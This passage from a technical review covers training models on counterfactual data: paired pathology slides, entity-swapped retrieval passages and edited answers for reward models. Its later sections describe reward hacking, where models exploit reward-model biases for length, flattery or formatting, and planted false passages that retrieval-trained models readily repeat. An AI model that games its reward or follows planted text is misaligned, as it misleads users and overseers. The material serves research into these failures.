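The fraction is the share of the remaining errors that the slide removes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues calculate EWA on the 13,717 test questions that three general-purpose models, voting without the slide, got wrong. PairSlide scored 67.35% with the slide and 57.76% without it, which gives an EWA of 15.29 on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper's abstract calls this a gain of 15.29% from image evidence, but the slide raised accuracy by only 9.6 points. For the same gain in accuracy, EWA is also higher when a model has a stronger prior. A model that gained 9.6 points from a blind score of 20% would have an EWA of 3.5.

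The choice of questions also affects the scores. Among the published models, Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest EWA, 4.32, although its accuracy with the slide is 22.06%, worse than guessing. It was one of the three models that voted on the questions, so the selection removed most of those it could answer without the slide, and its blind score fell to 3.06%.

*Paired sensitivity* measures how much the model's probabilities change between the two slides of a pair. It sums the absolute changes over all the answer options, then averages these sums over pairs. Each sum is between 0 and 2. In the necrosis example, "present" moves from 50% to 20% and "absent" from 50% to 80%, so the pair's sensitivity is 0.6.

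A model can have high sensitivity without detecting necrosis, for example by reacting to differences in staining. If it gives "present" a probability of 90% on one slide and 10% on the other, its sensitivity is 1.6, even if it chooses at random which slide gets 90%. Sensitivity also rises when a model becomes more confident without changing its answers. If the probabilities on the two slides move from 60% and 40% to 80% and 20%, sensitivity rises from 0.4 to 1.2.

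*Directional accuracy* measures how often the answers change the right way. Among pairs where the model gives two different answers and one of them is *y*₁, it is the share in which the model gives *y*₁ for *x*₁. Changes unrelated to the finding would score 50%. This measure can also mislead, since a model that gave the same answer for both slides in 95 of 100 pairs, and gave *y*₁ only for *x*₁ in the other five, would score 100%.

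Even a perfect reader would not change its answer on every pair, because a report describes the whole specimen while the slide shows only one section of it. Necrosis mentioned in the report may be missing from the slide.

### The comparison at equal steps

To isolate the effect of the loss, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained several models for 2,000 steps from the same starting point. The control for Pair-DPO had the same slides, questions and schedule, but used only the ordinary loss (cross-entropy). It is close to training on counterfactually augmented data. For mDPO, they made the worse input by removing the tiles relevant to the pathology. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

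| Training | Sensitivity | Directional accuracy | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.072 (0.067–0.080) | 59.1% (51.9–66.1) | 12.70 (9.91–15.49) |
| Ordinary loss | 0.084 (0.080–0.088) | 60.5% (55.4–66.4) | 12.55 (9.70–14.80) |
| Ordinary loss and mDPO | 0.090 (0.085–0.096) | 60.7% (54.5–67.0) | 13.94 (10.98–16.91) |
| Ordinary loss and Pair-DPO | 0.108 (0.102–0.114) | 65.5% (60.8–70.2) | 15.29 (12.38–18.21) |
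| mDPO pairs only | 0.067 (0.062–0.073) | 57.7% (50.0–65.1) | 13.88 (11.13–16.63) |
| Pair-DPO pairs only | 0.190 (0.180–0.202) | 64.8% (61.2–68.4) | 16.69 (13.96–19.43) |

Pair-DPO did better than the ordinary loss on all three measures, but the intervals overlap for every measure except sensitivity. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, especially since the models answered the same questions. Directly testing the difference for each patient would be more precise. The evidence that Pair-DPO improved the direction of the changes is suggestive.

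The sensitivities are also very low. A value of 0.108 means that swapping a slide for one with the opposite finding moved about five percentage points of probability on average. Training on real pairs alone raised this to between nine and ten points.

Most of PairSlide's lead over published models came before Pair-DPO. SlideChat has an EWA of 2.81, while the common starting point, trained on CleanSlide's questions with the ordinary loss, had 12.70. A version of SlideChat with all its parameters trained on the same data reached 9.40.

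Training only on tile-removal pairs gave a sensitivity of 0.067, compared with 0.090 when mDPO was combined with the ordinary loss. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues think the model learned to recognise missing tiles instead of comparing the evidence, the shortcut that Wu and colleagues had warned about. But the ordinary loss alone raised sensitivity from 0.072 to 0.084, so some of the drop may come from leaving it out. Sensitivity also stayed close to its starting value of 0.072, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing about opposite findings from tile-removal pairs. That is a problem for the method but weaker evidence of active harm. The test also favours Pair-DPO, because it uses real pairs like those in Pair-DPO's training data.

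Sensitivity rose as the researchers added real pairs and had not levelled off when they used all of them. They tested the model on new patients and sites, but only on findings it had seen in training. They did not, for example, train on pairs about necrosis and test on pairs about invasion.

### New hospitals and natural images

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues make two claims of transfer that need different evidence. The first concerns the trained model. They tested PairSlide, without further training, on 7,274 questions about BCNB, a collection of breast cancer biopsies, and 240 questions about CPTAC, another cancer collection:

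| Model | BCNB, blind → with slide | BCNB, EWA | CPTAC, blind → with slide | CPTAC, EWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlideChat | 44.8% → 50.9% | 5.67 | 37.1% → 42.5% | 3.66 |
| EAGLE | 42.8% → 55.6% | 12.48 | 17.5% → 44.2% | 14.28 |
| PairSlide | 49.4% → 59.0% | 11.16 | 42.4% → 57.6% | 15.28 |

PairSlide was the most accurate model on both collections, but seeing the slides raised EAGLE's score more. EAGLE gained 12.8 points on BCNB and 26.7 on CPTAC, while PairSlide gained 9.6 and 15.3. EAGLE was trained on preferences between answers, without pairs of slides. Its low blind score on CPTAC may partly reflect difficulty with blank images, but PairSlide's higher EWA there is still due in large part to its stronger prior.

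The comparison includes only published models, not the control trained with the ordinary loss, so PairSlide's advantage could come from CleanSlide's data instead of Pair-DPO. The researchers also did not measure paired sensitivity or directional accuracy on these collections. They have shown that the model remains useful in new hospitals, but not that its answers follow opposite findings there.

The second claim concerns the loss. For natural photographs, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained eight general vision-language models afresh on pairs from *NaturalBench* instead of PairSlide. Each question in this benchmark has different answers for two similar photographs.

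*NaturalBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of captioned photographs that image-text models confused. ChatGPT wrote questions whose answers should differ between the two photographs, and two people checked each answer. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and *group accuracy* counts a group only if the model answers both questions correctly for both photographs. People scored 92.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 55.1%, while guessing gives 6.3%. A language model without the images stayed at chance even after fine-tuning.

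Many models could tell the two photographs apart but often gave the same answer for both. GPT-4o answered a question correctly for both photographs 65.0% of the time. This rose to 94.0% when Li and colleagues adjusted the threshold between the two answers so that the model had to give a different one for each photograph. Guessing under that constraint would give 50%. GPT-4o could usually tell which photograph better supported an answer, the comparison that Pair-DPO trains.

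Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,886 pairs and tested on 1,182 others whose photographs did not appear in training. Four of the eight models show the range of results, with group accuracy first and sensitivity second:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary loss on pairs | Pair-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4%, 0.43 | 18.4%, 0.73 | 21.0%, 0.91 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 14.5%, 0.71 | 24.1%, 0.90 | 28.4%, 1.06 |
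| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.1%, 1.08 | 37.4%, 1.14 | 37.4%, 1.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3%, 1.13 | 38.9%, 1.18 | 39.8%, 1.28 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from training on the pairs with the ordinary loss. Across the eight models, Pair-DPO raised group accuracy by a further 0.06 to 4.28 points and sensitivity by 6% to 25%. For InternVL3.5-8B, sensitivity rose by 9% while group accuracy barely changed, which suggests the model mainly became more confident.

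These results show that the method works on another kind of image, but since each model learned from photographs, they don't establish that sensitivity learned from slides carries over to photographs.

The experiment also shows why the two correct answers must differ. An alternative method that used a similar photograph as the worse image, without requiring a different answer, had lower group accuracy than the ordinary loss on seven of the eight models. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes another method, for medical images, that selects a second image that is similar to the first but has a different answer.

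### What two patients do not share

Joshi and He found that editing a sentence can leave real evidence unchanged and so teach a model to ignore that evidence. Pairing slides from different patients has the opposite problem, because two tumours differ in much more than one finding. Pair-DPO cancels the effect of features the slides share, but it rewards the model for using any difference that tends to accompany the right answer.

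Such differences are common. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from several types of cancer and found strong dependencies between molecular markers and features such as tumor grade. Models trained on these data learned the combined signal of the markers and features, and their accuracy on one marker varied with the status of the other markers.

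Suppose the necrotic tumour has the higher grade in 80% of pairs and the lower grade in the rest. A model that recognises grade but not necrosis could then reach a directional accuracy of 80%, above PairSlide's 65.5%. Matching patients on grade as well would remove this clue but leave fewer pairs, and the supply of pairs already limits the method.

The labels are another weakness. Pathologists reviewed a sample of the questions that CleanSlide took from earlier benchmarks and estimated that the marked answer is medically correct for 86% of them. The review did not cover the new questions, most of which a language model extracted from reports.

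### Keeping a justified prior

Much of the work on edited inputs treats the prior as a fault to remove, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that in medicine it is legitimate knowledge, because a pathologist considers both what is visible and how common each diagnosis is. They report the blind score and leave the questions in the benchmark.

The argument is strongest when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a slide shows a feature three times as common in patients with the finding as in those without. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability is 25% and "absent" is still the best answer. A model that had learned from balanced pairs to expect the finding half the time would put the probability at 75%, answer "present", and be wrong three times out of four. Pair-DPO's small effect on the prior is therefore an advantage, and the ordinary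 questions in the rest of the training help preserve the real frequencies. PairSlide kept a strong prior, with the highest blind score of any model in the main comparison.

But the prior behind PairSlide's blind score of 57.76% could come from how often findings occur in patients or from habits in how the questions were written. Only the first is medical knowledge, and even that may not hold at a hospital with different patients. A strong prior also does the most harm to patients with unusual findings. On 2,501 questions that seven models all got wrong without the slide, PairSlide scored 46.78%, compared with 42.86% for the version of SlideChat trained on the same data.

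Combining a prior with evidence also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that diagnoses given a 75% probability are right about three times in four. None of the 51 pathology models covered by *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* has a published calibration check.

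## Passages edited to contradict what the model remembers

A language model's knowledge ends with its training data. Developers supply newer or more specialised information through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This helps only if the model uses the passages when they contradict what it learned in training.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduces a program that edits passages to contradict what a model remembers. It finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity of the same kind. In one example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 has "Taiwan" in place of "Germany". When asked whom the US fought in the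 First World War, the model should now answer "Taiwan".

Unlike most of the edits in earlier sections, this one makes the text false, so "correct" here means supported by the passage. The researchers graded samples by hand and judged 84% of the swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages.

To measure how often a model falls back on memory, they took questions that it had answered correctly with the original passage and asked them again with the edited one. If *p*ₒ is the share of old answers and *p*ₛ the share of new ones, the *memorization ratio* is

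*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

The ratio leaves out answers that are neither the old one nor the new one. A model that gives the old answer 10% of the time, the new one 40% of the time and something else 50% of the time has a ratio of 20%. Other answers were common. A T5 model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages, rarely gave the new answer more than half the time.

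Larger models relied more on memory. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio also rose when the search system used in training was worse. If the training passages often lack the answer, a model has to produce it from memory and learns that it can ignore passages.

### Training on swapped passages

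Longpre and colleagues then added swapped passages to the training data. The table shows the effect on the memorization ratio and on accuracy with unedited passages. NewsQA is a set of questions about news articles that the model had not trained on:

| Questions | Memorization ratio | Accuracy, unedited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Test set, answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
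| Test set, new answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

Accuracy rose most where memorized answers were least useful, so the model seems to have become better at reading passages in general. But the swaps also made the training set 25% larger than the baseline's, and every added passage contained the answer, while many of the retrieved passages did not. Some of the improvement may come from training on better passages, whether or not they contradicted the model's memory.

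### Passages that do not contain the answer

A search system sometimes returns a passage that doesn't answer the question, and a model that relies on every passage will then extract a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) therefore trained models to follow a relevant passage even when it contradicts their memory, and to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant.

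Li and colleagues' training set includes ordinary passages, passages with the answer swapped, irrelevant passages and missing passages. When the answer is swapped, the target is the new answer. When the passage is irrelevant or missing, the target is whatever the model answered before fine-tuning, even if that was wrong. Using the true answer would teach the model to give answers that are in neither the passage nor its memory, and the team found that such examples make a model more likely to ignore relevant passages too.

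Some of the irrelevant passages are on the same topic as the question. One question asks how British art survived in Normandy, but the passage describes how Norman art survived in Britain, mainly as stonework and metalwork. Models without the new training answered "stonework or metalwork".

After this training, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM was 24 times better at following swapped passages than after ordinary fine-tuning, and six times better at ignoring irrelevant ones. Removing either kind of passage from the training data severely reduced the corresponding ability.

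However, swaps were not the only way to make models follow passages. The next table gives the share of swapped test questions on which two models gave the new answer. None of the training sets contained a swap:

| Fine-tuning data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| True answer as the target for every passage | 15% | 37% |
| Passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter test of relevance | 33% | 54% |
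| Stricter test, without the noisiest dataset | 52% | 69% |

PaLM's score more than tripled when examples that rewarded it for ignoring the passage were removed. This supports the suspicion that adding passages that contained the answer caused part of the effect in the 2021 experiment.

### Separate answers from the passage and from memory

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. If the passage has been edited to say that Brazil, rather than Ukraine, borders Belarus and Romania, the model should answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. If the passage is empty or unrelated to the question, the answer from the passage should be "unanswerable".

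They trained several versions of an 11-billion-parameter T5 on Natural Questions. The scores are for the answer from the passage:

| Added to the training data | Original passages | Swapped passages | Unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.3% | 66.8% | |
| Swapped passages | 80.7% | 79.6% | |
| Empty and unrelated passages | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| All three | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
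| All three, with two answers | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

Each kind of training data improved the model's results on the other. Without swaps, the model answered "unanswerable" for only 28% of unrelated passages, even though it had trained on such passages. With swaps, it did so for 99%. Adding the empty and unrelated passages to the swaps raised accuracy on swapped passages by five points. Both tasks require the model to stop giving a remembered answer that the passage does not support, so the gains may reflect a real shared skill, but each figure comes from a single training run.

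The last two models were also more accurate on swapped passages than on the originals, by almost seven points. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the edited text may be slightly unnatural, and that the model can detect this. If so, the swaps have introduced a spurious feature, because a name that doesn't fit its surroundings is likely to be the answer.

On original passages, the model's answer from the passage and its answer from memory were the same 94% of the time, so the "memory" answer usually just copied the passage. On swapped passages, the two matched only 18% of the time, but the answer from memory was right in only 45% of cases, so the model often gave a second answer that was different but still incorrect. It must have detected that something was wrong with the passage, either from the style or because the new answer was implausible.

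### Preference pairs and a larger dataset

*Context-DPO* (2024) uses direct preference optimization to train models to follow a passage over what they remember. Each input consists of a question and a passage with altered facts. The preferred response gives reasoning and an answer based on the altered facts, while the rejected response uses the original facts.

These are response-side pairs, and every passage contradicts the model's memory, so the model can reduce the loss without using the passage. With β = 0.1, if it makes every remembered answer ten times less likely whatever the passage, and leaves the other answers unchanged, the loss on each pair falls from 0.69 to 0.58. Adding a second pair, with the original passage, the same two answers and the preference reversed, would prevent this. The same change would raise the loss on the added pair to 0.81, and the average over both pairs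 to 0.70.

The largest recent collection of swaps, *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026), is for ordinary fine-tuning. Released in April 2026, it contains 99,094 edited passages made from two older question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program chose each replacement from a bank of 76,953 entities of eight types, and the whole process took about five and a half hours on a computer without a GPU. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision.

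The program could edit 57% of the questions it started with. Most of the others had answers that weren't named entities, such as descriptive phrases or "yes" or "no". In an audit, all 200 sampled passages passed four automatic checks, but this was almost guaranteed because two of the checks, that the new entity is present and that the passage has changed, repeat conditions the program had already applied to every passage. None of the checks tests whether the edited passage makes sense. When "Amritsar" replaced "Chicago" in a passage about the actor David Soul, the text mentioned the Amritsar White Sox and placed the Indian city in Illinois.

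Ju and colleagues did not train or test any model on the dataset, so its size is not yet evidence that it works.

### Real passages compared with false ones

An experiment from June 2025 suggests that ordinary passages may be better training material than edited ones. Instruction tuning normally teaches a model to answer requests without any supporting text. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) describes a variant that puts a relevant passage before each answer and computes the loss only on the answer, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the passage.

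The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 29,000 examples with real passages. They then repeated the training with two kinds of passage written with the help of GPT-4o. The first kind supported a false answer, and the second described invented entities that the model could not know about. The tests were 11 question-answering datasets, including one made of questions where the passage conflicts with what models remember:

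| Passages in training | Conflict questions | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 52.9% |
| Real | 75.1% | 59.2% |
| Supporting false answers | 62.6% | 53.6% |
| About invented entities | 47.0% | 49.1% |

Training on false passages improved accuracy on the conflict questions by 8.5 points, but training on real ones improved it by 21. GPT-4o's style may partly explain the gap, since training on the passages about invented entities gave even worse results. The result is still evidence against the idea that a model must see contradictions in training to follow a passage that contradicts what it remembers.

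Li and colleagues had found that training on swaps helped a great deal, but their program made the training and test swaps in the same way. The two results are compatible if training on contradictory passages mainly helps with contradictions of the same kind.

When the researchers withheld the passages at test time, the accuracy of the model trained with real passages fell to about the level of standard instruction tuning or below it. They think the model gradually forgets facts it no longer needs to recall, and they suggest switching between two models depending on whether a passage is available.

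The training also seemed to carry over to images. The researchers built vision-language models on top of the trained language models, using the same image training for all of them. On AMBER, the share of named objects that were not in the image fell for all three models they tried, for example from 9.3% to 7.3% with Llama 2. But the share of descriptions with at least one hallucination fell only for Llama 2 and rose by six to seven points for the other two. (The paper's table marks a rise in this measure as an improvement.)

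### Using a premise only when it matters

Sometimes a model has to combine a new premise with facts it remembers. For example, it may be asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", it must accept the premise and still recall that the tower is in Paris. If the premise were instead that New York is in Canada, the answer would still be France.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on yes/no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning. When a question's premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60–75% to about 90%. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was near 50% and fine-tuning barely helped.

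Some of the contradictory questions may not have a clear answer. One premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The prompt doesn't specify which other facts about rain still hold, so a careful reader could answer either way.

Yamin and colleagues' second experiment avoids this ambiguity. They trained small models from scratch on a network of invented facts until the models could combine two facts to answer a new question. They then fine-tuned the models on questions with a premise. The premise changed the first fact in a third of the questions, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

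The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This gives the right answer when the premise changes the second fact, as in the question about Paris and Italy, but the wrong one when the premise is irrelevant. Accuracy on irrelevant premises stayed low throughout, although they made up a third of the training data. General forgetting does not explain the failure, because the same models reached 100% on a control task that required only a new answer format.

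Mixing the questions into the original training worked much better, and accuracy on the worst of the three groups approached 100%. If this holds for large models, developers may need to teach selective use of a premise early in training rather than at the end.

The models in the 2022 experiments learned to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones during fine-tuning. Their task was easier in one respect, because a model can tell whether a passage contains an answer by comparing it with the question. The question about the Eiffel Tower doesn't mention Paris, so a model has to recall where the tower is before it can tell that the premise matters. Fine-tuning on swaps doesn't train this step, since the swapped entity is always the answer.

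### Longer, rewritten and inconsistent passages

FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, has 4,992 questions according to *aiXamine* (2025), which includes it in a wider set of safety tests. It tests models on three kinds of passage. A model should answer "unknown" when the passage does not contain the answer, report the conflict when the passage consists of documents that support different answers, and follow the passage when it contradicts common knowledge. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models have particular difficulty with the third kind, where they often revert to common knowledge.

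This would be a good test of whether training on swaps carries over. The 2021 and 2022 experiments were run too early to use it, and Ju and colleagues only recommend it for future work. The existing evidence is less direct and differs for each kind of passage.

Swaps considerably helped the *DisentQA* model with passages that didn't contain an answer. But its unrelated passages were on completely different subjects from the questions, and Neeman and colleagues call this part a proof of concept. Li and colleagues tested their model on passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer, though they had also trained it on such passages.

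The closest evidence on rewritten passages comes from *COFFEQA*, where training on them improved small models by three to four points on simple swaps. Transfer from simple swaps to rewritten passages may be harder, because a model that has learned to look for a name that doesn't fit would not find one in a fluent passage written around the new answer.

This training is least likely to improve how models handle inconsistent passages. The program replaces every exact mention of the old answer, so the training data never include a passage that clearly states two answers and has "conflict" as the target. Swaps leave smaller inconsistencies, such as a pronoun of the wrong gender or an Indian city placed in Illinois, but the target answer doesn't reflect them. Training on such passages rewards a model for overlooking signs that a text is unreliable.

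Conflicts in real search results are also more varied. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators read up to ten Google results for each question and labelled the type of conflict. The types included complementary information, differing opinions, and facts that had changed over time. Learning to replace one entity with another does not teach a model what to do when two sources are both partly right.

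### False and planted passages

Every swapped passage is false, so the results above also measure how readily a model repeats a falsehood. In the 2021 experiment, training lowered the memorization ratio on familiar test questions from 27.1% to 1.9%. This means that when the model gave either the true answer or the false one, it chose the false one 98% of the time, up from 73% before training. Following the passage this closely is useful when it contains an update, but harmful when someone has planted false information in it.

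These tests do not reproduce a real attack. An attacker would write a more convincing passage than a program that swaps names does, but would also have to get the search system to retrieve it, perhaps alongside accurate passages.

Longpre and colleagues also tested absurd swaps, such as an organisation in place of a date, on a T5 model that had not been trained on swaps. When text replaced a date or number, the memorization ratio was at least 83% on questions close to the training data. They suggest that this reliance on memory could make models partly robust to obvious misinformation, though it hardly helped on questions with new answers. They did not repeat the test after training the model on swaps, but that training would probably have weakened the protection.

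Whether a model should follow a passage that contradicts its memory depends on how reliable each is, but training on swaps teaches the model to act as if the passage were always right. Suppose the passage is right with probability *p* and the model's memory with probability *m*, independently. Only the passage is right with probability *p*(1 − *m*), and only the memory is right with probability *m*(1 − *p*), so the model should follow the passage when *p* is greater than *m*. With *p* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.19 and 0.04, and the passage is almost five times as likely to be right. If half the passages are false, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.40, and the model should trust its memory.

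Several proposals would make trust depend on the source or the situation. Li and colleagues suggest training models on a ranking that places some sources above the model's own memory and others below it. They did not test this, and someone would have to decide which sources deserve trust. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposes "situated faithfulness", in which the model weighs its confidence in the passage against its confidence in its own answer.

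Another option is to show the user both answers, as *DisentQA* does. On the test data, a difference between them would be a good warning that the passage had been altered, since the answers differed for 82% of swapped passages and only 6% of original ones. But if the model was partly detecting clumsy edits, a well-written false passage would trigger this warning less often. The model's own answer would also be unreliable, since it was right only 31% of the time without a passage.

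A model could also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Longpre and colleagues found that, on familiar test questions, the model was less confident with the swapped passage than with the original in 74% of cases. A confidence threshold would stop some false answers, but it would also stop the model from reporting some facts that have really changed.

Developers could instead leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust its internal activity while it answers. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, to find features linked to following the passage. They tested three models on swapped passages for which each model had originally given its remembered answer. Strengthening a large set of features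 with an earlier method produced the new answer in 49% to 70% of cases, while putting worked examples in the prompt did so in 14% to 23%. Zhang and colleagues got higher rates with a smaller set, which had only eight features for Gemma-2-9B.

The models had therefore often registered the new answer without using it, much like the vision-language models that could detect a missing leg. Such an adjustment is also easy to reverse, so a developer could apply it to passages from a company's own records but not to pages from the open web.

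## Edited answers for reward models and edited records in reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization doesn't need a reward model, but many developers still train one to score answers. They use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several answers. The score should depend on the evidence, which here means whatever makes the text a good answer to the question. A faulty reward model gives higher scores for length, formatting or tone instead, and a language model trained on those scores learns to produce more of these features, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

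Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The reward models' choices between the two versions conflicted with the majority of three human judges 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The training data partly explain this, since annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two used one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found similar biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence in five newer, high-quality reward models.

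Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer is rejected reduced the conflicts from 39.4% to 32.5%. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues had to list the spurious features in advance, and they tested the models on those same five features.

### Ranked pairs and ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid needing such a list. Their method, Crome, edits the qualities that make an answer good. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer has a table that explains how greenhouse gases and changes in land use warm the planet. The other answer has a similar table without most of the explanation, and ends by referring to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

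Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that matter for this question: accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It then makes the preferred answer worse, and the other answer better, along one attribute at a time. To make the preferred answer less accurate, it writes that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that warming has one major cause. The reward model learns to rank the original above this worse copy. (The original also contains a mistake, since cleared land usually reflects more sunlight than forest, not less, but the ranking is still right.) To make the other answer more accurate, Gemini adds that the gases trap heat, and the improved copy ranks above its original.

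The second kind of pair attaches an unrelated question to two answers. If the question is how long to boil an egg, two texts about global warming both fail to answer it, so the label is a tie, even if one text is longer or better formatted. Srivastava and colleagues use both original and edited answers in these pairs because an edit to one quality often changes others. For example, removing an explanation to reduce clarity also makes the answer shorter.

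Ranked pairs use the usual preference loss. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ log σ(*d*) − ½ log σ(−*d*)

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward large differences.)

A filter keeps mainly the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original set of 60,000 pairs.

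A reward model could get every tie right by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score, and still favour longer or better-formatted answers among the relevant ones. The paper's description allows for this, since it says the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. The ranked pairs reduce this problem, but in part by naming the feature. To make the global warming answer less concise, Gemini padded it with filler, so the reward model learned directly that padding makes an answer worse. Length and format were therefore both named features in this example.

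### Did robustness reach features that nobody named?

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers borrowed from other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. reWordBench alters the same items in ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing, adding spaces around punctuation, or inserting irrelevant text. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B when it reads both answers together and picks one:

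| Training | Same source as training | RewardBench | Safety part | Reasoning part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

Crome did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, although it had not trained on them. That is evidence of transfer to features nobody named, but most of Crome's lead over RRM was also present on unaltered items. Crome led by 5.3 points on those and by eight on the altered ones, so at most about three points come from resisting the alterations. By the researchers' own measure, the alterations reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% of its original value and RRM's by 21.5%. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B named the attributes and wrote the edits, Crome's lead was 2.6 points on unaltered items and 3.2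 on altered ones, so at most about 0.6 points come from resisting the alterations.

The gains were also smaller for reward models that score each answer separately, the kind that reinforcement learning usually needs. With these models, Crome's lead on RewardBench was 2.0 points, and it did worse than RRM on the harder chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

In the ablations, ranked pairs alone gave the least robust model. Ties with irrelevant questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from keeping the original question and treating the winning answer as tied with a rewritten losing answer. A language model did the rewriting, matching the winner's content but keeping the losing answer's style. This may be because these ties cover a case that ties between irrelevant answers miss, where both answers are relevant and differ only in style.

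The researchers also used the reward models to choose among answers written by Gemma-2-9B. When each model chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, and the rest were ties. The answers Crome chose complied with harmful requests 39.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for RRM. Both figures were about 32% when the models chose between only two answers. Every reward model selected harmful answers more often when it had more answers to choose from, though the increase was smaller for Crome.

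Srivastava and colleagues say that robustness to very different spurious features "remains an empirical question". RM-Bench, which the Crome experiments did not include, would be a more demanding test. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than chance on the benchmark's hard items, which control for style.

### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

Crome starts from what a good answer should contain, while REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), starts from a particular reward model's mistakes. It looks for good answers that the model scores low and bad answers that it scores high.

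To find a good answer with a low score, the search uses a language model that already writes acceptable answers. At each step, the model proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the search picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text reasonably fluent. To find a bad answer with a high score, a second language model, trained on reversed preferences, proposes the tokens, and the search picks one that raises the reward instead.

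One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The search produced a refusal full of misspellings that scored −3.6, while a suggestion that might cause an allergic reaction scored 0.7. The refusal is safer, but so garbled that a person might not call it a good answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had learned best, kept the variants it misranked, and retrained it from scratch on the original pairs plus those variants. On one dataset this increased the training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, compared with 340,296 for RRM. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on that dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the misranked variants reduced accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely above chance.

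Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the models on answers with added verbiage, capitalised harmful words, repeated phrases or misspellings. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than that of RRM or ordinary training, though it did slightly worse on capitalisation. Nobody chose these features for the training data, but the paper's examples of failures found by the search include misspellings, odd capitals and wordy answers. The test therefore shows that the search finds common weaknesses, but gives less evidence about weaknesses the search missed. They do not claim universal robustness.

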